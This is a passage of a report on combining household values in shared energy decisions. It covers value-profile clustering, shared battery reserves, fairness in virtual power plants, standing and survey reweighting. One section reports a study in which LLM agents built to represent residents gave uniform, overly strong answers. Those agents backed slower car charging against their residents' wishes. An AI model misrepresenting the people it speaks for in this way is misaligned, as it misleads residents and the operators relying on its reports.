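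| Tolerance | Groups | Average distance between members' matrices | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

The distance between two matrices of zeros and ones is the square root of the number of entries on which they differ. An average distance of 2.47 therefore corresponds to about six differing entries out of 30.

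The 0.29 at the narrowest setting is hard to interpret because Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not specify how they combined the groups. It could be an average over pairs of people. In that case, at least 71 per cent of the pairs had identical matrices, since two matrices that differ at all are at least 1 apart. It could instead be an average over the 45 groups, which consisted of one large group and many much smaller ones, often with only one person. Counting the distance within each one-person group as zero would lower the average without making the matrices in the large group any more similar.

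They preferred the eight groups because these balanced a close fit with a result that people can interpret. They ranked the policies for each group using TOPSIS, a standard method that ranks options higher the closer they are to an imaginary best option and the farther they are from an imaginary worst one. The groups disagreed sharply. The sixth option, becoming a major energy supplier, came first in one group and last in another.

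These rankings are hard to reconcile with how participants divided their points. Together, the market and becoming a major supplier received only 14 of the 100 points, yet one or the other came first outright in four of the eight groups. Municipal leadership received 29 points but only tied for first, in two groups. Small groups could explain part of this, but the paper does not give their sizes.

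Another possible explanation is that Siebert and colleagues' corrections delete matrix entries only for options that a participant explained. The invented participant who explained only her first two choices gave municipal leadership three times as many points as the market. Yet her corrected matrix links municipal leadership only to leadership, but links the market to leadership, cooperation and cost-effectiveness. Any method that rewards options for serving more values will therefore rank the market higher. The corrections were designed to rank her values, and using the corrected matrix to rank options penalises the ones she explained.

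The municipality could compare each group's ranking with the points its members gave. If a group's first choice received few points, the municipality should not treat that choice as what the group wants.

### How much of the gain is automatic

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that giving groups different profiles substantially improves individual utility over a single profile. They measure utility as the negative squared distance between the profile and the person's own value system, with larger penalties for values that the person weights heavily. This measures closeness, so higher utility does not by itself mean that people get better decisions.

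Some improvement on this measure is inevitable. If an operator splits a group and gives each part its own best-fitting profile, the total squared distance cannot rise, because both parts could keep the old profile. If each person had their own group, everyone's utility would be zero, the highest possible value.

The gain from splitting a population can be large even when it has no distinct groups. Suppose thirty households have weights on security spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. Splitting them in the middle and giving each half its own mean reduces the average squared distance between the households' weights and the weight they are assigned by three quarters. Yet the two households on either side of the split have almost the same weight, and each is further from the households at the far end of its own group. To show that a population has distinct groups, researchers would have to find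 a larger gain than the same method produces on a population without them.

The comparison also favours the new method because the alternatives were the single profiles for p = 1 and p = infinity, which minimise other kinds of distance. A method that maximises total utility must do at least as well as both on total utility, even with only one group. The comparison leaves out the ordinary mean, which minimises squared distance and would have been a harder test.

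The tolerances are the weakest part of the evidence. The method is attractive because it lets people refuse a profile too far from their own values, but nobody asked the Dutch participants how much difference they would accept. Everyone got the same tolerance, calculated from the data, regardless of how willing they were to compromise. The experiment therefore shows how the groups change as a researcher adjusts the tolerance setting. Asking residents to choose a tolerance would be difficult, because few people could say what a distance of 1.86 between matrices means to them. An operator could instead show them decisions made under several profiles and ask which they would accept.

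A second case, with 36 countries from the European Values Study, offers some evidence that the groups can be meaningful. With median tolerances, the countries formed two groups. One was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity, while the other was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. The software had no information about geography, so this pattern is more persuasive than a rise in utility. However, the published matrices show the religious group as more favourable to both divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The labels of the two matrices may have been swapped.

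### Inferring groups from train journeys

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's choices instead of their stated value systems. The researchers assume that people broadly agree on how well each option serves each value but weight the values differently. The software has to learn the shared scores, a few sets of weights, and which set belongs to each person.

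The software first assigns each person to the set of weights that best predicts their choices, then adjusts the weights and scores to fit the people assigned to them, and repeats. This can settle on a mediocre solution, so the software keeps several candidates and occasionally changes one at random by adding or removing a group or altering the learned numbers. Throughout, it gives priority to scores that are consistent with the agreed meaning of each value.

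Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 388 people in Switzerland, who had each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. When a route was better on only one of these, which happened in 28 per cent of cases, the software could rank either route as more comfortable.

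One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7 per cent of a person's choices on average. Two sets matched 81.5 per cent and three sets 84.5 per cent. These were the three groups, averaged over ten runs:

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
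| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups fit people's reasons for travelling, even though the software had no data on trip purpose. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group, compared with 8 per cent overall. But people's purposes change from trip to trip, and the same person might pay for speed on a Tuesday and look for a cheap ticket on a Saturday. Households could likewise change groups between summer and winter, so an operator should not treat a household's group as permanent.

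The improvement from using three groups is also modest. The match rises from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent, which means correctly predicting about one more choice for every three people, who made nine choices each. Accuracy improved more when the researchers enforced the agreed definitions of the values less strictly in a supplementary test, where a single set of weights matched 89.5 per cent of choices. A single model with no value labels matched 96.4 per cent. Some of that may be memorisation, because the networks contain roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers and the data only 3,492 choices. Even so, much of what looked like disagreement between travellers may have come from forcing their choices into a weighted sum of three narrowly defined values.

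When two values usually favour the same option, choices can also leave their weights unclear. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for route choices on a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's. A household's charging times have the same problem, because they distinguish concern for the bill from concern for the climate only when the cheapest power is dirty.

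### From single choices to sequences

Decisions about a battery depend on each other, since energy sold at six o'clock is not available at nine. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such sequences of decisions. The software first guesses the groups from existing comparisons. It then acts in a simulation and regularly shows pairs of action sequences to randomly chosen people, who say which sequence they prefer overall and which serves each value better. The software uses their answers to revise the groups and to learn a way of acting for each group.

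The people in the tests were simulated as well. In one environment, 15 firefighters with five different value systems weighed professionalism against proximity, here meaning saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 agents with 14 value systems weighed reaching a destination by car against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. The researchers held back half of each agent's comparisons for testing.

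| | Firefighters, choices matched | Car, choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, without new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method for learning several objectives | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method did best in both environments, though its lead over the existing method was small for the car. The researchers built the simulated agents to choose by weighted sums, so the results show that the method can recover groups when people choose that way. They aren't evidence that households do, and the method would need fewer questions before anyone could use it with real residents.

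### Choosing the number of groups

In the Swiss study, the software always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, from two to twelve. More groups generally matched more choices, so the researchers needed a measure that also penalised groups that were too similar. They divided the disagreement between the two most similar groups by the share of choices that the profiles failed to match. This index was highest for two groups, but the researchers chose three because two hardly improved on one. That was a reasonable judgement, but the data did not determine the number of groups.

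The later method was less likely to use every available group. With a limit of ten, it found four or five groups among the firefighters, close to the true five. With a limit of 15, it found only four to six among the car agents, who had 14 value systems. This lower number is not necessarily a failure, since similar value systems may lead to nearly the same behaviour. In some runs, two groups with different weights ended up acting the same way.

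This suggests that an operator should group people by the decisions they would make, not by their value systems. If the software's only options are to keep 20 or 60 per cent in reserve, the operator needs at most two groups for that decision, however many clusters an algorithm finds. Groups that would choose the same reserve every evening can share a profile until the operator offers an option on which they differ.

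### One battery and two reserve levels

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if one group dominates each area. Thirty homes around one battery cannot be divided by area in this way. The households may have different values, but the battery can only be at one charge level at a time, even if some want it 20 per cent full and others 60.

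Ben's group of 21 households wants a 20 per cent reserve, while Anna's group of nine wants 60 per cent and never gets it under the mean profile. The operator could instead divide the battery, alternate between the two reserve levels, or draw lots.

If every household gets an equal share of the 200 kilowatt-hours, Anna's group controls 60 and Ben's group 140. Her group holds back 60 per cent of its share, or 36 kilowatt-hours, and his holds back 20 per cent, or 28. At 400 watts per home, Anna's nine homes have ten hours of backup and Ben's 21 have three hours and twenty minutes. Both groups get what they wanted, provided switches can separate their homes during a power cut.

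Without those switches, the 64 kilowatt-hours supply all thirty homes for five hours and twenty minutes. Anna's group has held back 24 kilowatt-hours more than it would have under a 20 per cent reserve. That energy would have supplied its own nine homes for another six hours and forty minutes, but shared among all thirty it lasts two hours. Ben's group gets the extra backup without giving up any income, so Anna's group has good reason to ask Ben's for a contribution.

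Alternating between profiles needs no new wiring. A proportional rota keeps the 60 per cent reserve on three nights in ten and the 20 per cent reserve on the other seven. The average backup is again five hours and twenty minutes, but the backup on any given night is either longer or shorter than that. The neighbour who needs his breathing machine for eight hours has enough backup on three nights in ten, whereas a constant reserve of five hours and twenty minutes would never be enough for him.

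| Arrangement | Backup for Anna's nine homes | Nights with at least eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean profile | 3 h 20 min | None |
| Divided battery, with switches | 10 h | All |
| Divided battery, without switches | 5 h 20 min | None |
| Fixed rota | 10 h or 3 h 20 min | 30% |
| New draw every night | 10 h or 3 h 20 min | About 30% |
| One draw for the life of the battery | 10 h or 3 h 20 min | All (30% chance) or none (70% chance) |

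A rota becomes much more useful if Anna's group can choose its nights. Its share of three nights in ten is about 110 nights a year. If four out of five power cuts happen on nights with a storm warning, and there are fewer than 110 such nights a year, her group can cover at least four fifths of the cuts. Ben's group loses little as long as the best prices come on other nights. On a cold, stormy evening with high prices, both groups will want control, so they need a rule for who chooses first.

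A nightly draw gives Anna's group the same share on average as the fixed rota, but less predictably. In about 8 per cent of weeks, her group would win no nights. The operator can follow a calendar instead, so there is little reason to accept that uncertainty. Drawing lots makes more sense for a decision that the street takes once and cannot divide, such as which of two sites to use for the battery. Even then, Anna's group gets nothing if it loses, although its 30 per cent chance may have been fair.

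All of these shares are proportional to the number of households in each group. If the operator gave each group an equal share instead, Anna's nine households would get every second night. Splitting Ben's group into two similar groups would then reduce Anna's group's share to one night in three. With the narrowest Dutch tolerances, a person alone in a group would get as much time as the largest group. The clustering setting would therefore decide who controls the battery. With equal shares per household, Anna's group keeps its three nights in ten however the operator sorts the other 21 homes.

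## Leaving the values with each household

A street can also do without collective or group profiles. Each household keeps its priorities to itself, and the operator coordinates only what the households do. The operator learns how much electricity Anna and Ben will each use or supply at six o'clock, but not that Anna worries about power cuts and Ben about his bill.

Some home-battery schemes already work roughly this way. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two American examples. Tesla's customers set a minimum charge for their own batteries, and the company doesn't sell energy that would take them below it. Base Power leases batteries to households and keeps them all above 20 per cent. If Anna and Ben each had a battery in a scheme like Tesla's, Anna could set her minimum at 60 per cent and Ben could set his at 20, without either having to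 persuade the other.

This is easy as long as the households' choices are separable, but sometimes they have to add up to a particular total.

### A range instead of an order

If the grid is short of power and thirty homes have to cut their consumption by a total of 15 kilowatts, a manager could order each home to cut 0.5 kilowatts. *Weak Control Approach to Consumer-Preferred Energy Management* (Shibasaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) proposes sending each home a range instead, such as 0.3 to 0.7 kilowatts. The household picks an amount within the range and doesn't have to give a reason.

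The controller repeats four steps:

1. It receives a target for the total saving from the power company.
2. It compares the actual saving with the saving that its model of the homes' equipment predicts, and corrects the target for the difference. A filter smooths out sudden jumps.
3. It divides the corrected target equally and sets a range around each equal share.
4. It measures what the households choose and starts again.

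If the corrected target is v and there are n households, each household can choose a value from (1 − γ) · v/n to (1 + γ) · v/n, where γ sets the width of the range. The households' choices must add up to v. Shibasaki and colleagues prove that if the model of the equipment is accurate, the system stays stable whatever the households choose within these rules. If the target and any outside disturbance hold steady, the total saving settles exactly on the target. Wide ranges can cause larger errors only while the total is still settling.

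Making the households' choices add up to the target is the hard part. If all thirty homes choose the minimum, they save 9 kilowatts instead of the required 15. Some households then have to save more than they would like, and the ranges do not determine which ones. Shibasaki and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling the households' choices as one joint decision that always meets the target.

A simulation tested the design on the air conditioning of five houses. House i bears a burden of u² + 6iu when it saves an amount u, so saving is easiest for house 1 and hardest for house 5. One version gave every house an equal share of the savings target. The other required only that the savings add up to the target and that no house save more than 20 per cent of its initial consumption. Both versions missed the target by the same amount over the whole run, but this was to be expected, because the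 simulated equipment responded almost at once and so the total did not depend on which house did the saving. The combined burden was lower in the second version, where house 1 saved the most and house 5 almost nothing.

The researchers call these choices "selfish", but the simulated households minimised the sum of all five burdens. A selfish house 1 would not volunteer for most of the work. Their formula shows how much this costs it. Suppose the five houses have to save 9 units in total, and ignore the 20 per cent limit:

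| Burden | Equal shares | Range of ±40% | No individual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 72.0 |
| House 2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 45.0 |
| House 3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 0 |
| House 4 | 46.4 | 27.1 | 0 |
| House 5 | 57.2 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Total | 178.2 | 154.4 | 117.0 |

Without individual limits, the total burden falls by a third, but house 1 bears five times as much as it would with equal shares. A range of 40 per cent either way protects house 1, but more than half of the reduction is lost. Whoever sets the width of the range decides how much can be asked of the people who mind least. If the burdens can be compared in money, houses 3 to 5 could pay houses 1 and 2 enough to leave all five better off, but the design includes no payments.

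### Agents that choose among plans

A range works for one quantity at one moment. With washing machines and car chargers, the question is usually when to run them. Khalid and Pournaras (2025), in *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, give each household a software agent with ten plans, each covering twelve hours in five-minute slots. One is the plan the household prefers. The other nine use the same total energy but move some of it to other times. The agent picks the plan with the lowest value of:

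(1 − β) · inefficiency + β · discomfort

Inefficiency is the mismatch between the households' total demand and the supply. Discomfort is the difference between a household's chosen plan and its preferred one, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference across the 144 slots. With β at 0 an agent considers only the grid, and with β at 1 it considers only its own household. The agents form a tree and pass totals up and down it, revising their choices over 50 rounds. They never share their full plans, so neighbours can't tell when someone does laundry.

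In simulations with 1,000 households, raising β from 0 to 0.3 made the plans noticeably more comfortable and the grid only slightly less efficient. Beyond 0.3, comfort improved more slowly and inefficiency grew faster, so Khalid and Pournaras suggest 0.3 as a balanced setting. But β is also a value weight, because it sets how much a household's comfort counts against a balanced grid. Each simulation applied the same β to every household. If households set their own, one that chose 1 would always get its preferred plan and leave the balancing to its neighbours. A street using this design therefore still has to agree on β, even though it doesn't need thirty value matrices.

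After the agents have settled on plans, they can swap individual slots. An agent seeking a different amount of energy for a slot looks for a household that has that amount and would prefer another. A matching service finds candidates, and the two agents decide whether to swap. When β was low, more than 80 per cent of agents had at least one slot to improve, and about 60 per cent found a match. The swaps did not change inefficiency.

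Khalid and Pournaras intend every swap to help at least one household and harm neither. Their test does not guarantee this, because the second household's agent checks only that the slot it gives up was not already what it wanted. A household that wanted 0.5 kilowatts, had 0.6 and received 2.0 would pass the test, even though the swap left it much further from its preferred plan. Comparing its discomfort before and after the swap would fix this. Real appliances are a bigger obstacle, because a household cannot trade away five minutes from the middle of a wash cycle.

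Their results on fairness depend on the measure. As β rises, the standard deviation of discomfort falls, which suggests a fairer outcome, but the Gini coefficient rises. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same discomfort and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of it. Suppose that five of ten households start with a discomfort of 0.2 and five with 0.4, and that later nine have none and one has 0.2. The standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.06, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.90. No household in the second case is worse off than the best-off households in the first, but one now bears all the discomfort. Whether that is an improvement is an ethical question, and households can't answer it by choosing their own plans.

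The procedure also favours some agents over others. At high values of β, agents near the top of the tree get closer to their preferred plans than those at the bottom, because they settle earlier. The matching service handles requests in order of arrival. An operator could at least shuffle the agents' positions in the tree every day.

### Language-model agents built from survey answers

Both designs assume that a household knows what it prefers and can tell the software. Most people have no settled view on, say, whether to turn their heating down by two degrees in return for £10. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tested whether residents could build a language-model agent to answer such questions for them.

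He screened 112 people in the United Kingdom and invited 36, of whom 12 completed the study. He chose them for variety in age, gender, technology at home and experience with AI. They went through three stages:

- A survey covered their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, running in Microsoft 365 Copilot, turned the answers into a written description of the person.
- In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added to it. They then answered several energy scenarios, compared their answers with the agent's and revised the description where the two differed.
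- A final survey presented five new scenarios. The agents answered the same questions separately, and participants did not see how the answers compared.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, though, agreement between agents and participants on the direction of the answers ranged from full to almost none. The agents did best where the participants agreed with each other, which is where an agent needs the least information about the individual.

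The errors followed a pattern. Some participants neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but no agent gave that answer. The agents also gave more "strong" answers and resembled each other much more than the participants did. One scenario proposed slowing all electric-car charging by 25 per cent during long periods of low renewable generation. When a participant and an agent took opposite sides on it, it was always the agent that supported it. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no personal information about it to use.

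Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants tested their agents on only a few questions and could correct the failures, so most finished the interview having just seen a good answer. They may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped make it. General statements can also feel personal, as they do in horoscopes. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which improves the match between their answers without making the agent better at predicting them.

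This sample shows a gap between trust and performance, but the cause is less certain. Fell had no comparison group that received agents without helping to design them, so the trust may have come from fluent writing rather than taking part. The study had 12 participants and used one model, so he makes no statistical claims. He also notes that views on unfamiliar questions shift from week to week, which makes a participant's later answer an imperfect standard. And the agents represented individuals, although a thermostat usually serves a whole household.

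For a street, similarity between agents is more worrying than any single mistake. If thirty households use agents built on the same model, the street could look unanimous about slower charging to the operator even when residents are evenly split. The model's general tendencies would then serve as a collective profile that no resident chose or can inspect. A resident who checks only her own agent won't notice, because detecting the pattern requires comparing many agents with the people they represent.

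Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that advises them and acts only with permission. That is a sensible starting point, but several also wanted an agent because they find energy decisions tedious, and tired people approve things without reading them. An operator could let an agent act alone only on the kinds of decision where it has given the same answers as its resident to questions it had not seen before. An agent that manages backup power also has to keep working when the internet connection fails. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) therefore tests nine models, including open-source ones that can run inside the home.

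### Sharing the gains

Even if every agent represented its household perfectly, some households could gain far more than others. Chen and colleagues study this in a virtual power plant whose operator buys energy from households and sells it on the wholesale market. The operator sets a price for each household to maximise its profit, and each household then decides how much to supply. A household's gain is the payment it receives minus the cost and inconvenience of supplying the energy.

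Suppose Anna and Ben each have a 10 kilowatt-hour battery. Anna keeps 60 per cent in reserve, so she can supply up to 4 kilowatt-hours, and Ben keeps 20 per cent, so he can supply up to 8. The operator wants 8 kilowatt-hours in total and can sell each one for 120 cents. In Chen and colleagues' model, supplying a kilowatt-hour is less of a burden for a household with more to spare. Suppose, then, that Anna supplies nothing below 50 cents per kilowatt-hour and Ben nothing below 10, and that each wants 10 cents more for every additional kilowatt-hour. The operator pays each household the lowest price it will accept, and that price applies to all the energy the household supplies.

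The gain then comes to 5 cents times the square of the amount supplied. If Anna supplies 3 kilowatt-hours at 80 cents, for example, she receives 240 cents, bears a cost of 195 and gains 45. The operator could divide the 8 kilowatt-hours in several ways:

| Rule | Anna supplies | Ben supplies | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Total gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 3 kWh | 5 kWh | 45 | 125 | 170 | 5,625 |
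| Same price | 2 kWh | 6 kWh | 20 | 180 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Same share of capacity | 2.7 kWh | 5.3 kWh | 36 | 142 | 178 | 5,057 |
| Same gain | 4 kWh | 4 kWh | 80 | 80 | 160 | 6,400 |
| Highest total gain | 0 | 8 kWh | 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |

Maximising the total gain gives everything to Ben. The price he needs to supply his eighth kilowatt-hour also applies to the first seven, so doubling his supply quadruples his gain, and the total is largest when one household does all the supplying. Maximising the product of the gains gives each household 80 cents. The product is zero if either household gains nothing, and adding 10 cents to the smaller gain increases the product more than adding 10 cents to the larger one.

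Ranking by product also avoids part of the problem of comparing people. If a cent were worth twice as much to Ben as to Anna, his gains would double in every row, and so would every product. The ranking would stay the same, whereas a ranking by total could change. But for the same reason, the product gives no extra weight to a household for which every cent matters more, such as one in debt. The ranking also depends on where zero is set, which here is the position of someone who doesn't take part.

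Chen and colleagues use the total and the product to judge outcomes, while the operator in their model still maximises profit. They prove that when the operator needs only a limited amount of energy, a wider gap between two households' capacities generally raises the total and lowers the product. If Anna could supply 5 kilowatt-hours and Ben 7, the most profitable division would give them 61 and 101 cents. The total would be 163 instead of 170, but the product would be higher.

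They then add fairness constraints. One requires the operator to pay both households the same price, which cuts Anna's gain from 45 cents to 20 because the operator lowers her price and raises Ben's. In their two-household model, equal pricing never helps the less flexible household. Requiring equal gains protects that household at the expense of the more flexible one. Equal prices, equal shares of capacity and equal gains are possible together only if nobody supplies anything.

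Chen and colleagues also applied the model to 1,233 Norwegian households, using data from an experiment in which electricity prices varied. They sorted the households into three groups by how much they could supply and assumed a severe shortage:

| Full equality of | Total gain of households | Operator's profit | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity | +11.91% | −0.69% | Lower |
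| Price | +29.42% | −2.32% | Lower |
| Gain | +50.47% | −6.45% | Higher |

Equal gains raised the total in this case but lowered it for Anna and Ben, so the effect depends on the numbers. The percentages come from a model, and no Norwegian household received these payments. The model assumes that the operator knows exactly how each household responds to prices.

The group with the most flexibility contained more high-income households. Under equal prices, this group's gains grew while those of the least flexible group shrank. Anna, by contrast, has little capacity only because she chose a large reserve. Some people would say that she gave up earnings for security and is owed nothing. The neighbour with the breathing machine keeps the same reserve and earns as little, but he has no real choice. The pricing software treats all of these households alike because it records only that they have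 little to sell.

### Decisions that still need a common rule

For separable decisions, such as the reserve in a private battery, a collective profile would only impose an unnecessary compromise on households. Voluntary swaps let households settle more decisions themselves, provided the software checks that neither side is worse off.

However good their agents are, households still need a common rule for the charge level of a shared battery. They also need to agree on the settings of the coordinating software, such as β, the width of the ranges and the rule for dividing the gains. But residents can discuss one number for β much more easily than a table of 30 entries, and an operator can show them what different values of β would have meant last winter.

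Households have the least individual choice during a shortage. Suppose thirty homes want 2 kilowatts each, or 60 in total, and the cable can carry 45. If the software cuts everyone by the same percentage, each home gets 75 per cent of what it wants. If two homes with medical equipment keep their full supply, the other 28 get 73 per cent. Protecting those two homes reduces the others' supply very little, but the software will do it only if somebody has written it into the rule.

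Without the rule, the wiring or the households' wealth tends to determine which homes are restricted. Chen and colleagues note that solar panels at the far end of a power line are more likely to push up the voltage, so software that optimizes only for efficiency switches off the same homes' panels more often. Households could also be sold exemptions. Fell's scenarios included a fee of £10 a day to keep charging a car at full speed and a payment to avoid rolling blackouts. A household's willingness to pay depends on how much money it has as well as how much it needs the power.

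Households on a street could combine the two approaches by first agreeing on each home's share of power in a shortage and then letting their agents trade those shares. A family that is away for the weekend could pass its share to a neighbour with a sick child without anyone having to compare their values. The households have to agree on the starting shares beforehand because there is no time to consult everyone once a cable is overloaded.

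## Who is counted, and what a count of values can justify

An agreement about sharing power also affects people who had no part in it. On the street with thirty homes, an account holder may be one parent in a family of five, or a landlord who lives in another town. Before the households can reach an agreement, or anyone can average their values, somebody has to decide whose values count.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the decision about whose values count "standing". He separates it from measurement (how to find out what each person values) and aggregation (how to combine the answers), and argues that each involves ethical choices. Designers have to make these choices before the system starts, because the software could survey people about who should count only after somebody had told it whom to survey. Democracies have the same problem, as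 when women in the United States first got the vote through a vote by men.

### One turbine and four boundaries

Suppose the street wants to charge its battery from a new wind turbine near a village. Assume that only two values matter, cutting emissions and protecting the landscape, and that everyone agrees on how well each option serves these values. The scheme builds the turbine if the mean weight on the landscape is below 0.5. The 30 account holders give the landscape an average weight of 0.3, the 45 other people in their homes give it 0.4, and the 50 villagers give it 0.8.

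| Who counts | People | Mean weight on landscape | Turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holders | 30 | 0.30 | Built |
| All residents of the street | 75 | 0.36 | Built |
| Residents and villagers | 125 | 0.54 | Not built |
| The same, plus future people who care most about the climate | 250 | 0.37 | Built |
| The same, plus future people who care most about the landscape | 250 | 0.72 | Not built |

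Nobody changes their mind between the rows, and the operator uses the ordinary mean throughout.

Account holders pay for the battery and lose money if it earns too little, which is a reason to count only them. But other people bear some of the burdens. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They benefit from speed, while everyone else gets more of the pollution, and the car's driving doesn't take that into account because only the occupants have standing. A battery that learns only from its account holders would leave out the villagers' interests in the same way.

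A list of a system's stakeholders can easily omit such people. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza divide stakeholders into the owner, the builder and the users. A villager who buys no power from the turbine is a user only if the term is read broadly, though their traffic example does include residents who want quiet streets.

Some consultations let outsiders take part but keep their answers separate. When the Dutch municipality of Zoeterwoude consulted its residents on the energy transition, 71 people from elsewhere also took part, and the municipality used codes to distinguish them from residents in the analysis (Gemeente Zoeterwoude, 2024). Policymakers can then see whether the two groups disagree before anyone decides how much the outsiders' answers should count.

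Future people are harder to include because nobody can survey them. Baum suggests proxies, people who answer on their behalf. The last two rows of the table give future people as many votes as everyone alive. One proxy assumes they will give the landscape 0.2, and the other 0.9. The choice of proxy determines the result, and both choices are reasonable. Gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân (2025) names its open landscape among the things it wants to pass on in good condition, but future residents will inherit the climate as well. The number of votes is just as arbitrary. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, in which case a proportional count would leave today's residents with almost no say. A fixed limit on emissions would protect future people without anyone inventing their answers.

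### The same question in a village and a country

Real consultations also suggest that the boundary changes the profile. Between 2022 and 2024, about 28,000 people took part in seven Dutch PVEs on sustainable energy, two of them national, two regional and three local. *Who is listening* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) found that national participants often mentioned security of supply and protecting the climate. Regional and local participants mostly gave priority to other values, such as the landscape, health and the character of the place, and seldom mentioned security of supply. Wind and solar power on land ranked in the upper half of the options nationally, but one or the other came last in each of the five regional and local consultations.

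The results aren't directly comparable, because the consultations offered different options. The consultation for the energy ministry also asked how much insecurity and instability people would accept in the energy system, which may have prompted some of the answers about security. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people who may have to live beside a turbine care about different things from people who only need its electricity.

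Súdwest-Fryslân had 89,987 residents in January 2020. The least popular option in its consultation was to become a major energy supplier for the rest of the country. If everyone in the Netherlands had an equal vote on that option, the residents, who would live near the turbines, would have about half a per cent of the votes. One participant feared a repeat of Groningen, the province where gas extraction caused earthquakes while the whole country profited.

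### Who took part in Súdwest-Fryslân

Even when everyone inside the boundary may answer, most don't. The 1,376 participants were 1.8 per cent of residents aged 14 and over, which was a record for this type of consultation. The municipality had advertised in the local newspaper and on social media and had written to 10,000 households. Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, compared the participants with the population:

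| | Participants | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | About half |
| Aged 14 to 25 | 4% | 14% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 48% | 35% |
| Low level of education | 5% | 30% |
| High level of education | 62% | 26% |
| Generate their own sustainable energy | 45% | 13% |

The population age figures leave out children under 14, who could not take part. The education figures cover the whole province, and the 13 per cent is the share of households with solar panels.

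These differences matter because the groups answered differently. Women gave more points to municipal leadership and fewer to the market. People who generated their own energy gave more to residents' own initiative, the option that drew most of the mentions of self-determination. A control group of 68 people, recruited through a commercial panel, included fewer people who generated their own energy (28 per cent) and seemed less worried about every option. Someone with solar panels, or with strong objections to turbines, has more reason to spend half an hour on an energy survey.

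Mouter and his colleagues had hoped that online consultations would attract people who stay away from public meetings. Young people were over-represented in Utrecht, but the same method had the opposite result in Súdwest-Fryslân. De Vries and colleagues compared the seven later consultations and describe the samples as largely representative by age, gender and education. That may be right, but it leaves out interest in energy, the trait that mattered most in Súdwest-Fryslân. Three of the four researchers also have a financial interest in Populytics, a company that sells PVEs.

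Larger cities have similar trouble. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite the participatory budget of Paris, considered one of the most successful. In 2023, 137,622 people voted, about 6.5 per cent of residents. They also cite studies which found that low turnout biases such budgets in favour of wealthier citizens.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The usual correction gives more weight to people from under-represented groups. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 46 of the 1,192 participants who gave their age (3.9 per cent) were under about 25, compared with 13.9 per cent of the population. To restore the balance, each young participant counts as 13.9 ÷ 3.9 = 3.6 people, and each older one as 86.1 ÷ 96.1 = 0.9.

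Young people gave about 13 points to becoming a major supplier. The overall average was 5.05, so everyone else must have given about 4.7. The reweighted average is:

0.139 × 13 + 0.861 × 4.7 = 5.9

Spruit and Mouter also get about 6. When they reweighted the results by sex, age and education, the averages moved by at most two points. These imbalances therefore probably don't affect the order of the two most popular options, which are eight points apart.

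Very unequal weights make the result less precise. Correcting for education means counting each participant with a low level of education as six people and each highly educated participant as 0.42, so an answer from the first group has about 14 times the influence of one from the second. By a standard approximation, the 1,192 weighted answers provide only as much information as fewer than 500 equally weighted ones.

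Reweighting also assumes that the people who took part resemble those in their group who did not. Of the 46 young participants, 36 already generated their own energy or were otherwise involved in sustainable energy. Counting each young participant 3.6 times therefore gives more influence mainly to young people who are already involved, rather than to those who have never thought about the subject. Reweighting cannot represent a group that has no participants.

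A correction may also leave out the trait that causes the bias. Suppose people who generate their own energy gave 28 points to residents' own initiative and everyone else gave 19.6. With 45 per cent of the participants in the first group, the average is 23.4, close to the real figure. If that group made up 13 per cent, as the solar panel figures suggest, the average would be 20.7. None of Spruit and Mouter's three corrections adjusts for whether people generate their own energy.

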